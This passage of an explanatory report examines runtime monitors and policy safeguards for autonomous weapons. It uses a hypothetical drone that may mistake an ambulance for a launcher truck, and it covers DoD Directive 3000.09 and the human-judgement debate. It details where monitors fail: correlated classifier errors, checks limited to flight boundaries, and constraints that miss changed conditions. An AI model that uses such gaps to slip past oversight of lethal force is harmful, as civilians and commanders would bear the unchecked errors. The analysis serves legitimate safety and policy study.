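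A second classifier with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the first one's, would approve about 9 of those launcher trucks and, on average, 0.1 other vehicles, so about 1 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong. But if half of the vehicles that fool the first classifier always fool the second, for example because both mistake roof ladders for launch rails, the second would approve about five of the other vehicles, and about 36 per cent of the approved targets would be wrong.

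A second classifier can therefore prevent many mistakes, but it does not provide the kind of guarantee that a monitor provides for a geographic boundary. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may not help either, because an ambulance seen through dust can look much like the launcher trucks in the training images. The proportion of launcher trucks may also change. If the enemy withdraws nine of the ten, the classifiers' error rates stay the same, but a much larger share of the attacks will be on the wrong vehicles.

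### When withholding fire is the safer choice

If a monitor cannot establish that a target is lawful, the obvious backup is to withhold fire. This prevents an irreversible mistake and usually leaves time for a better decision. The drone might get a clearer view of the ambulance, or an operator might learn that the hospital is expecting a patient. If the vehicle turns out to be a launcher truck, somebody may be able to attack it later.

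Full braking is a good backup in the running example because it always reduces the danger from the wall, but withholding fire may not reduce danger if the target is about to kill someone. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher truck rather than an ambulance. Attacking an ambulance would kill four people, while a launcher left alone would kill 12 if it fired. The table compares the expected deaths, excluding the launcher's crew.

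| Chance that a launcher fires before anyone else can stop it | Expected deaths if the drone attacks | Expected deaths if it withholds fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The better choice depends on two probabilities that the monitor cannot measure. Even a calculation that favoured attacking would not make the attack lawful, because the law of war also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets.

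Withholding fire is most dangerous in defence, where there may be no time to reconsider. A missile detected 15 kilometres away and flying at 300 metres a second gives a ship 50 seconds to respond. In May 1987, the US frigate *Stark* did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft in the Persian Gulf, and the aircraft hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Human crews made both decisions, and a default of either firing or holding fire would have been wrong in one of the two cases.

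### Checking whether the mission is still achievable

Some harmful or useless decisions break rules that a monitor could check, but ordinary flight-safety checks do not include those rules. Suppose the vehicle in the running example must stop at a checkpoint 10 metres in front of the wall and cannot reverse. When it is 200 metres from the wall, it needs 180 metres to stop and has 190 metres before the checkpoint. The collision monitor allows one cycle of full acceleration because the vehicle can still stop 7.9 metres short of the wall. But that is 2.1 metres past the checkpoint, so the vehicle can no longer complete its mission.

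Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, extend the monitor to cover this case. They describe a mission by its required checkpoints, its goal, its restricted regions and the fuel budget that remains. For each proposed command, the monitor works through these steps:

1. It predicts the vehicle's next state and updates its progress through the mission.
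2. It tests whether the vehicle would be safe and could still finish the mission within the rules and the budget.
3. It repeats the prediction and the test for a fixed number of steps.
4. If any test fails, it rejects the command, and a backup controller slows the vehicle and keeps it in its lane.

They tested the monitor in a driving simulator by corrupting the planner's commands. Some faults made the vehicle skip a checkpoint, some sent it towards a restricted region, and others delayed it until it could no longer finish within its budget. They ran each of six methods 108 times with the same traffic and faults. The table shows four of the methods.

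| Method | Missions completed (%) | Mission faults detected (%) | Runs that violated a restricted region (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44 | 0 | 31 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44 | 0 | 31 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44 | 41 | 29 |
| Vehicle safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73 | 59 | 15 |

The Simplex monitor detected no mission faults because it had no mission rules. The monitor that checked the rules only in the present detected many faults, but often too late to save the mission. A collision monitor that waits until the vehicle reaches the wall has the same weakness. Looking one step ahead gave a success rate of 52 per cent, and looking four steps ahead raised it to 72 per cent. Looking further ahead gained almost nothing.

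Tsai and Hariri also replaced the rule-based planner with a driving network trained by reinforcement learning, in 36 runs per method. The network completed 28 per cent of missions by itself, 25 per cent with a Simplex monitor for vehicle safety, and 75 per cent with the mission-level monitor. The network had not trained on these missions, so its low completion rate without a monitor is unsurprising. The results suggest that the mission-level monitor can work with a learned source of commands.

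In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of feasible commands, depending on how far it looked ahead. The reported averages appear to come from only six runs per setting, so they are too uncertain to show which setting is best.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 failed runs that used their monitor. The backup took over in all 30 but did not rescue the mission, and 24 of the runs included a vehicle-safety failure. They conclude that the main problem was the backup's limited ability to recover, although in nine runs the monitor also detected the mission fault late or not at all. The backup slows the vehicle in its lane, which cannot make up for a missed checkpoint. A backup that could replan the route might, but its added complexity would make it harder to verify.

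The success rate may include runs in which the vehicle broke a restricted-region rule. A violation rate of 15 per cent means about 16 of the 108 runs, but only six of the 30 failed runs included a restricted-region violation. If both figures describe the same runs, about ten of the successful runs also included one, and the success rate would be a poor measure of safety for a drone near a hospital.

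The study concerns autonomous driving with goals that people set in advance, and the injected faults broke exactly the rules the monitor checked. The same method could stop the drone from leaving its box or running out of fuel for the flight home. It would not stop the attack on the ambulance, which skips no checkpoint and enters no restricted region. If the mission were to destroy three launchers, the monitor might even count the attack as progress.

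### Monitoring in military projects

In the X-62A flights, runtime assurance enforced measurable limits, such as airspace boundaries. A successful boundary test is no evidence that runtime assurance can also check whether a learned system has chosen the right target.

For a review published in October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each responsible for one Pentagon AI project, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their projects continuously after deployment.

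The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under development, so ten answers are too few to show how common this is. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Continuous monitoring is also broader than runtime assurance. It could mean that a team reviews errors every month, which might reveal that a network confuses ambulances with launcher trucks only after the network has made that mistake.

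### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The drone in the example fits this definition, even if an operator is watching and can stop it, because the operator chose a type of truck rather than particular trucks. Under the directive, a general type does not count as a specific target group.

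Several of the directive's requirements bear on the sortie:

- **Time and area.** Testing, training and doctrine must provide enough confidence that the weapon will complete engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator.
- **Stopping or asking.** If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.
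- **Human judgement.** The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- **Failures.** The weapon must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The directive counts jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure.

The first two requirements resemble runtime assurance because they include a limit to check and a fallback for when the weapon cannot stay within it. However, the directive does not prescribe a monitor or any other architecture, and it sets no numerical failure rate. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean "never engaging targets", so a drone that always held fire would not meet the requirement.

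The attack on the ambulance would meet the limits on time and area, so the drone would not be required to stop or ask unless the commander had set another constraint that the drone could check. It would still be an unintended engagement, which the directive defines to include force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target. The directive addresses this risk mostly before the sortie. Before development begins, senior officials must verify that the design and intended use account for risks to non-targets. Before the weapon enters service, they must verify that tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy action. A separate regime must monitor for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures.

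Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. For bases and crewed vehicles, the exemption covers defence against attacks that leave little time to respond or are meant to overwhelm the defences, when withholding fire can do the most harm. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

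A weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings take it substantially outside what officials approved. Retraining a network behind a flight-safety monitor can therefore require a new review even though the monitor's proof is still valid, because the proof covers where the aircraft flies but not what it attacks. Airworthiness approval doesn't cover what the aircraft attacks either.

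When the Pentagon issued the directive in 2023, Michael Horowitz, who headed the policy office behind it, said that it sets requirements and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### Is the 2023 text still in force?

The directive dates from 2012, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the latest update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered a new update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was about 3 September. In late July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since, so the requirements above may have changed.

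In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied personnel at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new text sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Nguyen and Horowitz note in their assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

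CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that an update to the directive should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The 2023 text does not apply to unarmed platforms. If an unarmed drone mistook the ambulance for a launcher truck and sent its position to a gun crew, the drone itself might fall outside the directive, although the people in the ambulance would be in as much danger as if the drone were armed.

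### Are enforced limits enough?

One position is that a brittle learned system can be acceptable if enforced limits confine it to a suitable task. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended a version of this by proposing an "ethical governor", a component that blocks lethal force unless encoded rules of war and engagement permit it. The 2023 directive also accepts delegation within limits, but it also requires testing and human judgement. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but says people must be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

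None of the enforced limits in the example sortie depends on whether a vehicle is an ambulance, but a commander can use them to make the drone less likely to meet one. Suppose four ambulances cross the 400-square-kilometre box during each sortie, and the drone attacks 1 per cent of the ambulances it meets. Over 100 sorties, there is a 98 per cent chance that it will attack at least one. If the commander confines the drone to 25 square kilometres with the same density of ambulances, the chance falls to about 22 per cent. In an area with no civilian vehicles, the drone could be just as bad at recognising ambulances and still not harm one.

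This is the best argument for bounded delegation, but it relies on the commander's knowledge of the area as well as on the monitor. If the hospital starts evacuating patients, 40 ambulances may drive through a box that was empty in the morning. The monitor will still enforce the boundary, but the reason for choosing it will no longer hold. Arkin's governor would not necessarily help, because its rule against attacking ambulances would still depend on a classifier to recognise them.

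The opposing position is that war produces situations no list of limits can anticipate, so a person has to judge each use of force in its circumstances. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. It has long argued that decisions about matters such as proportionality require human judgement. AP reports that the AI company Anthropic also wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, while Hegseth insisted on any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic was asking to limit how the military could use its technology, and one can support that without believing that machines could never make these judgements.

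The sortie partly supports this position. A person might wonder why a launcher truck was driving towards a hospital, ask whether an evacuation had begun, or wait to see who got out, even if nobody had written a rule about roof ladders beforehand. But the crew of the *Vincennes* also used human judgement, and an operator who sees the same blurred image as the network may make the same mistake.

Human judgement also takes time. An operator who has to review 60 proposed targets an hour has one minute for each, including any time spent asking others for information. If more than half the proposals are wrong, as in the first classifier example, approving them routinely would be disastrous. An operator with one proposal an hour and a live view of the road would have a much better chance of noticing the ambulance, though the launcher trucks might fire in the meantime.
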